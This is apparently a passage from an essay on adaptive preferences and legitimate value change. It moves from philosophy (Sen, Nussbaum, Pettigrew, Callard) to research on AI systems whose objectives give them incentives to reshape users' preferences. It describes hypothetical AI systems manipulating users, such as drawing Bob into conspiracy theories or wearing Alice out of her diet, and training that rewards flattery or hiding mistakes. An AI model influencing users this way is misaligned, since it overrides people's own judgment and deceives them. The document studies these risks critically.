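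Sen applied a similar idea to poverty. He thought people with little hope of improvement often stop wanting what they lack, so their contentment is poor evidence that they are doing well. He cited a 1944 survey in Singur, near Calcutta, a year after the Bengal famine began. In it, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region. The widows may have come to regard poor health as normal. They may also have felt it was not their place to complain, which would be preference falsification rather than adaptation.

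The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, a woman in Kerala who carried bricks at a kiln for decades while men moved on to better-paid work. She did not protest, and seemed to regard this as the way things were. Nussbaum concludes that governments should secure certain basic capabilities for everyone, such as health, bodily safety and the ability to plan one's own life, whether or not people have learned to want them.

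Serene Khader warns in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) that outsiders can easily misread such cases. A woman who eats last and least may want a full meal as much as anyone would, even if she seems to believe that she deserves less food. Suppose the meal would benefit her by 5, but she expects her husband's anger to harm her by 8. She eats less to avoid his anger, so teaching her to value herself would be useless and insulting. A safe place to go or an income of her own might change what she does at once.

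Khader argues that outsiders have reason to be suspicious of a woman's preference when it harms her basic well-being, she formed it in bad conditions, and she would probably give it up in better ones. But Khader treats this suspicion as a reason to ask the woman about her life and work out with her what would improve it. This is better than taking her choices at face value or overruling them, because she usually knows things about her situation that the outsider does not.

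### Four tests of a change

Philosophers and economists have proposed several tests for whether a new value should count. These are based on how the change came about, what the new value is, whether the person endorses it on reflection, and whether she can still revise it. The table applies these tests to four familiar kinds of change.

| Change | Origin | Content | Endorsement | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
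| Education | pupils rarely consent, but may hear reasons | depends on the school | common, though schooling shapes how pupils reflect | possible if pupils learn to criticise |
| Propaganda | hides or distorts evidence | can be good or bad | common when it succeeds | difficult while critics are silent |
| Religious conversion | anything from long study to coercion | believers and non-believers disagree | almost universal at first | depends on whether the convert can leave |
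| Parenthood | often chosen, but attachment needs no argument | most people admire love for a child | common | parents can reconsider, but can't undo it |

Voorhoeve considers only the origin of a change when he lists what might discredit a later preference. His list includes coercion, oppression, very limited circumstances and damage to a person's ability to think. Judging a change by its origin explains what is wrong with propaganda and forced conversion.

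A stricter rule that counted only changes people consent to or reach by reasoning would exclude too much. No child can consent to her first lessons. New parents seldom come to love their baby through reasoning, and the rich children in Delhi became more generous after sharing a classroom with poor ones, without needing to be persuaded. A good process also does not guarantee a good result, since someone can study freely for years and come to admire cruelty.

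If we judge the content of a new value, we can object directly when someone comes to admire cruelty. *A Reformulation of Normative Economics for Models with Endogenous Preferences* proposes ranking outcomes partly by welfare and partly by virtue. Suppose one policy scores 10 for welfare and 2 for virtue, and another scores 8 and 6. The first is better on welfare alone, but the second ranks higher, by 14 to 12, if both scores count equally.

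But someone has to decide what counts as virtue. The officials who commissioned China's new textbooks presumably thought the values in them were good. Propaganda for a good cause would also pass this test, and people cannot use the test to settle whether a religious conversion was an improvement unless they first agree about the religion.

A person asked whether she endorses her new value will usually judge the change by the values it gave her. This weakens endorsement as a test, though it seems to avoid imposing anyone else's standards. A convert, for example, may say that she was blind before and can now see. Successful propaganda also makes people grateful for it, so their approval cannot show that it did them good.

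Endorsement is better evidence that a value is good when it comes from a process that people sometimes reject. If a school can make 95% of its pupils endorse whatever it teaches, good or bad, their endorsement is no evidence either way. At a more open school, perhaps 70% of pupils would endorse good values and only 20% would endorse bad ones. A pupil's endorsement is then 3.5 times as likely if the values are good, which would raise an even chance that they are good to about 78%.

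Judging the change by the person's earlier values is no more neutral. A woman brought up among slaveholders may once have thought opposing slavery was wicked, but that opinion should not count against her later opposition to it.

Another option is to ask what she would prefer if she knew everything relevant and reasoned perfectly. In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2020) objects that such idealised preferences may have little to do with the actual person. Someone who already knew everything might have no wish to read, but it would not follow that reading is pointless for someone ignorant. Thoma suggests that any idealised reasoning should start from the person's present ends and leave the fundamental ones unchanged. This works well for correcting mistakes about means, but it cannot help when a person's fundamental ends have changed, because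 the answer would depend on whether the reasoning started from the old ends or the new ones.

One test of a change of value is whether the person can still revise the new value, which we can judge without deciding which value is right. A school passes if it teaches pupils to find faults in what it tells them, and a sect fails if it cuts members off from everyone who disagrees. Parenthood is harder to classify because parents cannot undo having a child, and most would refuse a pill that ended their love for it. They still seem to pass if they can hear objections and think about them honestly. A parent can do that, and can even conclude that having children was a mistake, while continuing to love them.

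Where people disagree about what is good, the most useful tests of a change in values are how it came about and whether the person remains open to revising it. The person's endorsement of the new value also counts for something if they could have refused the change. In extreme cases, though, we still have to judge the value itself, because a person could come to value cruelty freely, endorse it and remain willing to discuss it.

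### Choosing a life one cannot imagine

People sometimes have to decide whether to change before they can apply any of these tests. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned without it and changes what they care about. *1. Premise one* (Ammann, 2023) gives the examples of parenthood, immersion in an unfamiliar culture and a brush with death.

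In Paul's best-known case, you have the chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it and say it is wonderful, but they are vampires now, and you can't know what it is like until you are one too. She argues that deciding whether to have a first child is similar. Under standard decision theory, a woman should estimate how good each outcome would be for her and how likely it is. If she can't know what it would be like to love her own child, she can't estimate how good that life would be in the usual way, by imagining it.

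She could instead look at how other parents have fared. Paul replies that an average might not apply to her, and that relying on it would mean setting aside her own view of how she wants to live. This seems too strong, because people sensibly rely on others' experience when deciding whether to have an operation, and she can do the same while still thinking about what matters to her. The better objection to relying on other parents is that they are also judging by values that parenthood gave them.

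Paul suggests that people can choose such an experience to discover what it is like and who they will become. That makes sense of some decisions to have a child or move abroad. But it would give someone just as much reason to try heroin, unless she also had a way to decide which discoveries were worth making.

### Adding up past, present and future selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew treats a person's earlier, present and later selves rather like members of a group whose opinions she has to combine. In a simple version, the value of an option is

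*V* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + *w*₃*u*₃.

Here *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃ are how highly the past, present and future selves rate the option, and the weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ add up to 1. The future self is the one who would exist if she took that option. If she is unsure what will happen, she averages over the possibilities according to how likely each is.

Voorhoeve's artist rates banking at 0.3 now but would rate it at 1 if he became a banker. He rates life as a struggling artist at 0.8. Suppose he would still give it 0.8 if he stayed an artist. Suppose also that as a teenager he mostly wanted to be rich, and would have rated art at 0.2 and banking at 0.9.

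| Weights on past, present and future | Art | Banking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

With the first set of weights, he should remain an artist. If he moves a tenth of the total weight from his present self to his future self, he should become a banker.

Pettigrew lets people choose their weights with considerable freedom. He thinks past selves can deserve some weight because the present self benefits from their sacrifices. His formula is a useful way to set out the problem, but in close cases like this one the choice of weights decides the answer. The formula also requires the artist and the banker to rate lives on the same scale. If the banker's 1 represented only as much satisfaction as the artist's 0.8, banking would score only 0.66 with the second set of weights, and art would again score higher.

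The formula also gives a future self the same weight no matter how he acquired his values. A man deciding whether to join a sect would have to count the enthusiasm he would feel after being indoctrinated. He could give his indoctrinated self less weight, but he would then need the test of origin to set the weights.

### Aspiring to a value

The philosopher Agnes Callard is more interested in gradual changes that people work towards. A student may take a music class because she suspects that classical music is worth loving, although it still bores her. Callard calls this aspiration. Ammann quotes her description of aspiration as acting on an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good".

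Callard thinks a student can rationally set out to value classical music before she can give the reasons a music lover would give. The student may have to promise herself chocolate to stay awake through a symphony, but she regards her boredom as something to overcome. She expects to understand her reasons better as she goes on, and she measures her progress by the person she is trying to become.

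Aspiration describes good education well, and also the convert who attends services for years before she believes. It may also describe a couple who look after their friends' children before having their own. It describes sudden conversions less well, and does not describe propaganda at all when people don't know anyone is trying to change them.

An aspirant may be wrong about what she is beginning to grasp. A cult recruit may also feel that he does not yet understand something important, and treat his doubts as a failing to overcome. If he comes to love the cult, his later approval cannot show that his first impression was right. Callard explains how someone can reasonably pursue a value she does not fully have, but the aspirant still needs some independent check on whether the value is worth having.

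### Legitimate and illegitimate change

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann argues that some changes of value are legitimate and others are not. She worries that AI systems can increasingly affect what people value. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) add in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that it is unclear what aligning an AI with someone means once that person's preferences change.

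Ammann uses "legitimate" to describe how something came about, not whether the result is good, much as political philosophers do when they discuss governments. She compares people who all come to love jazz. One man suspects he is missing something and spends weeks listening carefully. A woman joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion on its members. Someone else becomes obsessed after a website keeps recommending jazz videos.

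The love of jazz is the same in each case, so any moral difference must lie in the process. Ammann suggests that this difference depends on how far people direct the change themselves, and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. The careful listener could have given up at any time, while the cult set out to remove that ability. She regards the website as a mixed case, because it forced nobody to watch but may have encouraged a compulsive habit.

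Some readers objected that people take on the values of almost any group they join, usually without deciding to. If legitimacy requires self-direction, much of ordinary upbringing and friendship may not qualify. Ammann presents her account as a starting point and says she wants to test it against parenting and education. A less demanding version would require only that people can question a value and leave the group, which would allow most friendships and still exclude the cult.

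Another objection concerns changes that people choose. A man might be offered $1 million for each pill he takes, where each pill makes him 1% more like a mass murderer. He might take one for the money and then find the next a little easier to accept. He takes every pill voluntarily and could stop after any of them, but he becomes less and less likely to want to. One could require him to approve of the whole course in advance, but then no change could count unless it was acceptable under a person's earlier values, and the woman brought up among slaveholders could never legitimately change her mind.

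Another objection is that a change of values can be acceptable even if nobody can stop it halfway. Someone crossing a hanging bridge may have good reason to commit to reaching the other side if stopping in the middle is dangerous. Perhaps a change is also acceptable if the person would approve of it both now and after ideal reflection. Ammann sees the appeal of this, but doubts that ideal reflection would lead each person to a single answer, or that anyone could know the answer in advance.

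She accepts that her view rules out even some changes that would do good. She would not press a button that made everyone in the world peaceful if nobody could resist or reverse the change. She thinks that a rule allowing such exceptions would risk much worse outcomes, since the next person with a button might be just as sure of his own values. People who expect wars to kill millions may think peace is too much to give up.

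## Learning values from people whose values change

Many AI systems learn what to do from the preferences of the people who use them, so their designers also have to decide which changes of value should count. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine that Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat more healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget this and order fast food. The assistant must either go against what she wanted earlier or overrule what she wants now.

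The assistant may also have helped to change her mind. Suppose its designers trained it to make her as satisfied as possible in the long run. Keeping her on a diet is hard, and the assistant may find it easier to soothe her worries about her health until she no longer wants to diet. She would end up truly satisfied, although this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

### How a system learns a reward function

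Designers of AI systems often represent what a person wants by a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. They usually look for the numbers that best explain people's recorded choices, such as which of two chatbot answers a person prefers, rather than asking people for the numbers. They then train the system to produce outcomes that score highly. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback.

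People do not always choose what they like best, so designers need a model of how choices relate to rewards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the most common one, called Boltzmann rationality. For two options, the probability of choosing A is

*P*(A) = 1/(1 + e^(−β[*R*(A) − *R*(B)])).

*R* is the reward function, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is 0 she chooses at random, and when it is very large she almost never makes a mistake. If β is 1 and she picks A 73% of the time, the model puts A's reward 1 unit above B's. If she picks it 88% of the time, the gap is 2 units.

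Using one fixed reward function is convenient because it gives "the best thing to do" a clear meaning and lets designers pool answers that people gave on different days. Like Stigler and Becker, these designers treat tastes as stable, and they attribute any inconsistency to error. But suppose a man always chose A in January and B in June. A reward function fitted to both months would rate the options equally, which is wrong about him in both months.

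A more fundamental problem is that choices alone don't determine what people value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that even favoring simple explanations of those choices cannot rule out absurd ones, such as that people are trying to get what they least want. To learn values from choices, designers have to assume something about how people make mistakes.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

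Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how much moral judgments vary over a couple of weeks. They showed people pairs of imaginary patients and asked which one should receive the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, past violent crimes and time on the waiting list.

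Participants could take part in up to five sessions of 60 pairs each, with up to three days between sessions. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order to make the repeats harder to recognise. The results concern the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, out of 1,227 who passed the attention checks.

On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. A rate of 20% would mean, for example, choosing patient A eight times and patient B twice. People were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. They were less consistent on pairs they found difficult, and people who weighed more features were less consistent than people who relied on a few.

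Keswani and colleagues looked for changes in how people decided by estimating each person's weights on the eight features separately for each session. For each pair of sessions, they used each session's weights to predict the person's answers to 10,000 new pairs, and measured how far the two sets of predictions agreed beyond chance. If the predictions agreed on 80% of pairs and would have agreed on 50% by chance, the score would be (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Scores tended to be lower for sessions further apart, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

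The researchers split people at the median on each measure, which gave four groups.

| Repeated answers | Estimated weights | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | relied on fewer features |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | relied on fewer features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | kept weighing many features |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | weights kept shifting |

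Each pattern has two possible explanations. People who came to rely on fewer features may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case a system should learn from their later answers, or they may have been tired, in which case it should learn from their earlier ones. People whose weights kept shifting may have thought about each case afresh, or may have paid little attention. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which explanation is right from people's choices alone, even when they collect those choices over time, and that future studies should also ask people for their reasons.

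Noise could explain even more of the results than they suggest. Someone whose values never changed but who answered carelessly would give different answers to repeated pairs. Her 60 answers would also yield different weights each time, and the measure of shifting weights can only rise, because it adds up the changes from one session to the next. She would therefore land in the group that was unstable on both measures.

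The repeated pairs provide an estimate of the noise. If people changed their answers 12% of the time both within and between sessions, there may have been no lasting change. If the rate was 12% within a session but 20% between sessions, some people had probably changed how they decided. Kiley and Vaisey used similar reasoning to separate lasting changes of opinion from temporary ones.

Unstable people were also harder to predict. A small neural network trained on each person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those stable on both. A language model trained on everyone's answers together did worse overall, but the gap between these groups was only 5 points.

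Some of this error is unavoidable. If someone gives their usual answer to a question 85% of the time, nobody can predict their answer correctly more often than that, even with perfect knowledge of their values. In three of four tests, predictions for the most unstable group grew worse as more questions passed since training. This is better evidence of real change, though growing fatigue could have had the same effect. The study also lasted only about two weeks and asked laypeople about imaginary patients, so it cannot show how a doctor's values change over a career.

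### Reward functions that change

The participants in Keswani and colleagues' study changed without any AI system trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues study AI systems whose actions can alter a person's reward function. In their framework, a person's "cognitive state" includes her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each state has its own reward function, and each action by the system can affect both the world and the person's next state.

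In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially dislikes them and rates seeing them at −100. But one exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further exposure at +100. If the system stops, he returns to his original state. We can assume for simplicity that leaving him alone is worth 0 in either state.

The system's best course depends on which of Bob's preferences are used to rate the exposures. Real-time reward uses the preferences he has at the time of each exposure, initial reward uses his original preferences for all of them, and final reward uses the preferences he has at the end for all of them. The table gives the total score for showing him conspiracy content every time.

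| Number of exposures | Real-time reward | Initial reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | +100 |
| 2 | 0 | −200 | +200 |
| 3 | +100 | −300 | +300 |
| 10 | +800 | −1,000 | +1,000 |

If the designers use real-time reward, the system should convert Bob whenever it plans for more than two steps, because his later enthusiasm outweighs his first objection. If they use final reward, it should convert him even when it will act only once, because his objection no longer counts.

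Initial reward protects Bob if he starts in his original state. But if the designers first measure his preferences after he has become a conspiracy theorist, the system should, by this standard, keep him one. If he lost interest by chance, it should draw him back in, even though he would by then object. Retraining the system on his latest preferences might not help, since a converted Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories.

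Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an influence incentive if every best policy makes the person's preferences develop differently from how they would have if the system had done nothing. This definition includes changes that are unplanned side effects.

They argue that common training methods resemble these objectives. Recommendation systems often count clicks as they happen, which is close to real-time reward. People rate a chatbot's answer after reading it, which is closer to final reward, so training may favour answers that flatter them or hide mistakes. If a therapy chatbot's designers learn a client's preferences once and then optimise for them, the chatbot may keep encouraging unhealthy thoughts that the client would later have questioned. The matches are only approximate, because real training is more complicated.

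Adding up Bob's rewards requires the original Bob and the converted Bob to rate their experiences on the same scale, a difficulty that Pettigrew's weighted sum also faces. If they do, and the ratings are accurate, a defender of real-time reward could say that ten exposures give Bob 800 units more than none. But both Bobs would have reason to exaggerate. If the original Bob rated the first exposure at −1,000, the total for ten exposures would fall to −100 and the system should leave him alone. The converted Bob could then rate the others at +200 each, which would bring the total back to +800, and the two could keep raising their ratings indefinitely.

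Changing the story but not the mathematics can also change what seems right. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa. She does not want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has exercised she is glad of the nudges, and wants them even for times when she will be tired again. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob, although some would call the nudges paternalistic. If the two cases differ morally, no general formula that uses only the rewards and how they change can get both right.

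One difference is that conspiracy theories are usually false. A cognitive state includes beliefs as well as values, so Bob may have the same values as before and only have acquired false beliefs that make the content seem important. Carroll and colleagues mention that designers could judge outcomes as the person would if his beliefs were correct. That would help Bob, but not someone who came to care about different things without acquiring false beliefs.

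### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the person's at each moment | a change pays if later satisfaction outweighs early objections |
| Final reward | the person's at the end | earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | the person's at the start | can lock in old preferences, or make the later person miserable |
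| Natural shifts reward | the person's as it would have developed without the system | the system cannot help the person improve on that path, and may still influence them |
| Constrained real-time reward | the person's at each moment, but the system must not alter how preferences develop | may allow little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | the person's now, looking one step ahead | harmful influence can pay at once, and the system is less capable |
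| Privileged reward | that of one state the designers choose | designers must know which state is right |
| ParetoUD | every state the person could reach | one objecting state can block a change |

A system scored by someone's initial preferences can still have reason to change them, as Carroll and colleagues show with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one he would hate it. A system that serves his initial ambition should push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes. The natural shifts objective has the same result, because without the system he would have kept his ambition.

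Making the system short-sighted does not solve the problem either. A system that looks only one step ahead can be expected to use clickbait, which gets more attention at first but later leaves users disillusioned. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

But a longer horizon makes slow forms of influence possible and gives them time to increase total reward. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which a system can permanently change someone's reward function. If the average real-time reward after the change is higher than any the system could achieve without it, a long enough horizon always gives the system an incentive to influence the person. For instance, if the change reduces reward by 1,000 units once and then adds 1 unit a day, it produces a net gain after 1,000 days.

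ParetoUD, their own proposal, would allow only clearly good influence. The system may follow a policy only if the person, in every state they could reach, would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it must choose one that cannot be improved by the values of one state without becoming worse by the values of another. This rules out converting Bob, but also nudging Diana. Under this rule, a maths tutor could not teach a girl algebra if even one of her possible future selves would rather have had no tutor, though tutors are meant to help people change.

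These examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show that such failures are common. Carroll and colleagues also point out that people manage without a formula when they help friends whose preferences change. But a system that deals with millions of people needs some objective, and any objective its designers choose will give more weight to some versions of a person than to others.

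### How an assistant could slow a change of values

Bob's system moves him away from his earlier preferences. An assistant could instead hold people to values they would otherwise have left behind. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models this kind of value lock-in in a person or a society.

Each user in the model has values *V*, and each assistant has an estimate *M* of them. The environment has values *E*, which are the ones that would work best under present social conditions. All three are lists of numbers, but one number each is enough to show the mechanism. At every step, the assistant moves its estimate a fraction λ of the way towards the user's present values:

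*M*′ = *M* + λ(*V* − *M*).

The user learns from the environment at a rate *w*. Conversations with the assistant also pull her towards its estimate with strength α:

*V*′ = *V* + α(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*).

The full rule adds random exploration and a pull towards the values of the user's friends. If we leave these out and the environment moves by a steady amount *v* at each step, the user and the assistant eventually move at the same speed as the environment, each some distance behind it.

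At that point *M* rises by *v* at every step, so the assistant's rule gives λ(*V* − *M*) = *v*. The assistant's estimate therefore trails the user by *v*/λ. The user's values also rise by *v*, so her rule gives

*v* = *w*(*E* − *V*) − α*v*/λ.

Rearranging this gives her distance behind the environment:

*E* − *V* = (*v*/*w*)(1 + α/λ).

Without an assistant, α is 0 and she lags behind the environment by *v*/*w*. If *w* is 0.1, α is 0.2 and λ is 0.05, the assistant multiplies this lag by 1 + 0.2/0.05 = 5. When the environment moves by 0.01 at each step, she lags by 0.5 instead of 0.1.

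Tomašev and colleagues reach the same result using calculus. They write the user's position relative to the environment as −*v*(α + λ)/(λ*w*), which is negative because she is behind. Dividing the top and bottom by λ gives the formula above.

"Lock-in" is a strong word for this case, because the user keeps changing as fast as her surroundings do, but it fits better after a sudden shock. If the environment jumps once and then stays still, a user without an assistant closes nine tenths of the gap in 22 steps under the same rules. A user with an assistant needs 133, because the assistant's estimate still reflects her old values and keeps pulling her back. In simulations with 1,000 users, Tomašev and colleagues likewise found that recovery took much longer when assistants had a strong influence and were slow to update.

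Users may not notice the problem. In the model, how much they rely on an assistant depends on how well it matches their values, not on how well those values suit the world. With the numbers above, the assistant's values stay 0.2 behind the user's, however strongly it influences her. At the model's default settings, she would use it about 82% of the time, whether her values were 0.1 or 0.5 behind the environment. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Flattery would make it worse by hiding the remaining mismatch.

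The effect can also spread to institutions if they follow public opinion. Suppose that outside pressures such as new technology change the environment, and that at each step it also moves 5% of the way towards the population's average values. Without assistants, the environment would change at 67% of the speed that the outside pressures alone would produce, and with assistants at 29%. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation, because users whose values change slowly hold back institutions, which then slow everyone further.

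The model's conclusions depend on two debatable assumptions, one of which is that assistants pull people towards the values they used to hold. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems changed people's opinions, but an assistant that argues for a new view, as the chatbots that defended moral theories did, does not pull people towards their old values. Nobody yet knows how large α is for a real assistant, or whether the pull is always towards past values.

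The other assumption is that people do better when their values match their environment. Tomašev and colleagues say that this is not an ethical claim and that resisting a social change can be a moral duty. If a society were sliding towards slavery, an assistant that kept its users five times further behind would be helping them and others.

One suggested remedy is for assistants to update faster. Raising λ from 0.05 to 0.2 would cut the lag from five times its normal size to twice. Another is to weaken the assistant's influence whenever the user's values are far from those the environment calls for, but a designer would need to know what those values are. During a propaganda campaign, this remedy might also weaken the assistant's support for the user's old values just when they could protect her.

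### Telling argument from pressure

The remedies so far do not distinguish between a woman who is persuaded by a good argument and one who gives in to pressure. Three broader proposals come closer to doing so.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should aim to meet standards that suit its social role, such as those of a good assistant, rather than to satisfy the user's preferences. They think everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate these standards. People already hold professionals to such standards. For example, a financial adviser may not frighten a client into buying a pension, even if the client is later glad to have one.

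Standards of this kind would judge how the system behaves, not which values the person ends up with, so nobody would first have to decide which values are best. A good assistant would not tell Bob falsehoods, even if he might later be grateful. But the people who write the standards would still have to define pressure, and the systems they are regulating may have influenced their views. A rule about the assistant's conduct also does not settle what it should do when something other than the assistant has changed the user, as when advertising has made Alice want fast food.

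Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, would instead limit how a system may affect the development of preferences. They think people have preferences at several levels, from passing wants to lasting values, and they propose five constraints:

- The system should not set a person's immediate wants against her deeper values.
- She should endorse the outcome when she looks back on it.
- There should be limits on how far and how fast the system changes her preferences.
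- It should not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape them.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The constraint on factual errors would rule out the system that misleads Bob. Requiring endorsement would not, because Bob would judge by his final preferences, and he is content once converted. Kanwal and Tran don't apply the factual constraint to moral disagreements, so an assistant that defended a bad moral view without saying anything false would satisfy it.

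The limit on change does not separate argument from pressure either. Kanwal and Tran add up the differences between a person's preferences in each period and what they would have been under some baseline. A manipulative advertisement that shifts someone's preferences by 5 units for two periods uses 10 units of the allowance, while a good argument that shifts them by 2 units for ten periods uses 20. A lasting improvement can therefore use more of the allowance than a passing whim. A more generous baseline would help, and for education they suggest the influence of a human tutor. They leave the choice of baseline and limits to later work, and accept that leaving people alone is the wrong standard when their existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination.

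Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, address the difference between argument and pressure most directly. They object that a ranking of options leaves out people's reasons for holding it. If a society stops accepting slavery, for example, a record of its preferences shows only that one ranking replaced another, not why. They want "thick" models of value, which also represent people's reasons and how their values support each other.

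If people's reasons were recorded, one could ask whether a new value improves on the old one. Edelman and colleagues suggest that it might do so by correcting an error or omission, or by resolving a conflict between existing values. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact might come to see both as forms of respect, and this could explain when each should come first. If Alice gave up her diet because she realised it was making her ill, her new preference would correct an omission, but she would have no such reason to give if the assistant had simply worn her down.

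In one early version of this approach, a language model interviews people about hard cases, such as how a chatbot should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The model asks what they would pay attention to when choosing their words, rather than recording slogans like "pro-life". Participants in Keswani and colleagues' study could have answered similar questions about why their judgments had changed.

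The weakness is that people can find reasons for almost anything, including changes in their values caused by pressure. An interviewer may also suggest reasons that people then accept as their own. Edelman and colleagues raise this problem for systems that record values as plain text, but it applies to their interviews too. They acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical.

They also want to reform the institutions around AI systems. A user may want real connection with other people, but a platform measures engagement, its managers count daily users, and its investors look at quarterly revenue. If a company earns more when people scroll compulsively, a better model of what users value will not be enough to make it change its product. Reform could remove a motive for pressuring users, but someone would still have to judge which changes in their values came from good arguments.

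Developers could at least test how much an assistant's influence depends on the side it takes. They could have it argue for opposite conclusions with randomly chosen volunteers, as in the experiment with rival moral chatbots. If it persuaded 40% of people when arguing one side and 10% when arguing the other, the first side might have better arguments, though the volunteers might also have leaned that way from the start.

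They could then tell the volunteers exactly how the assistant had tried to persuade them, and see who changed back. Those who didn't might still be influenced by the assistant, just as Halpern's terminally ill patients may have kept following a pre-ticked box even though they knew about it.
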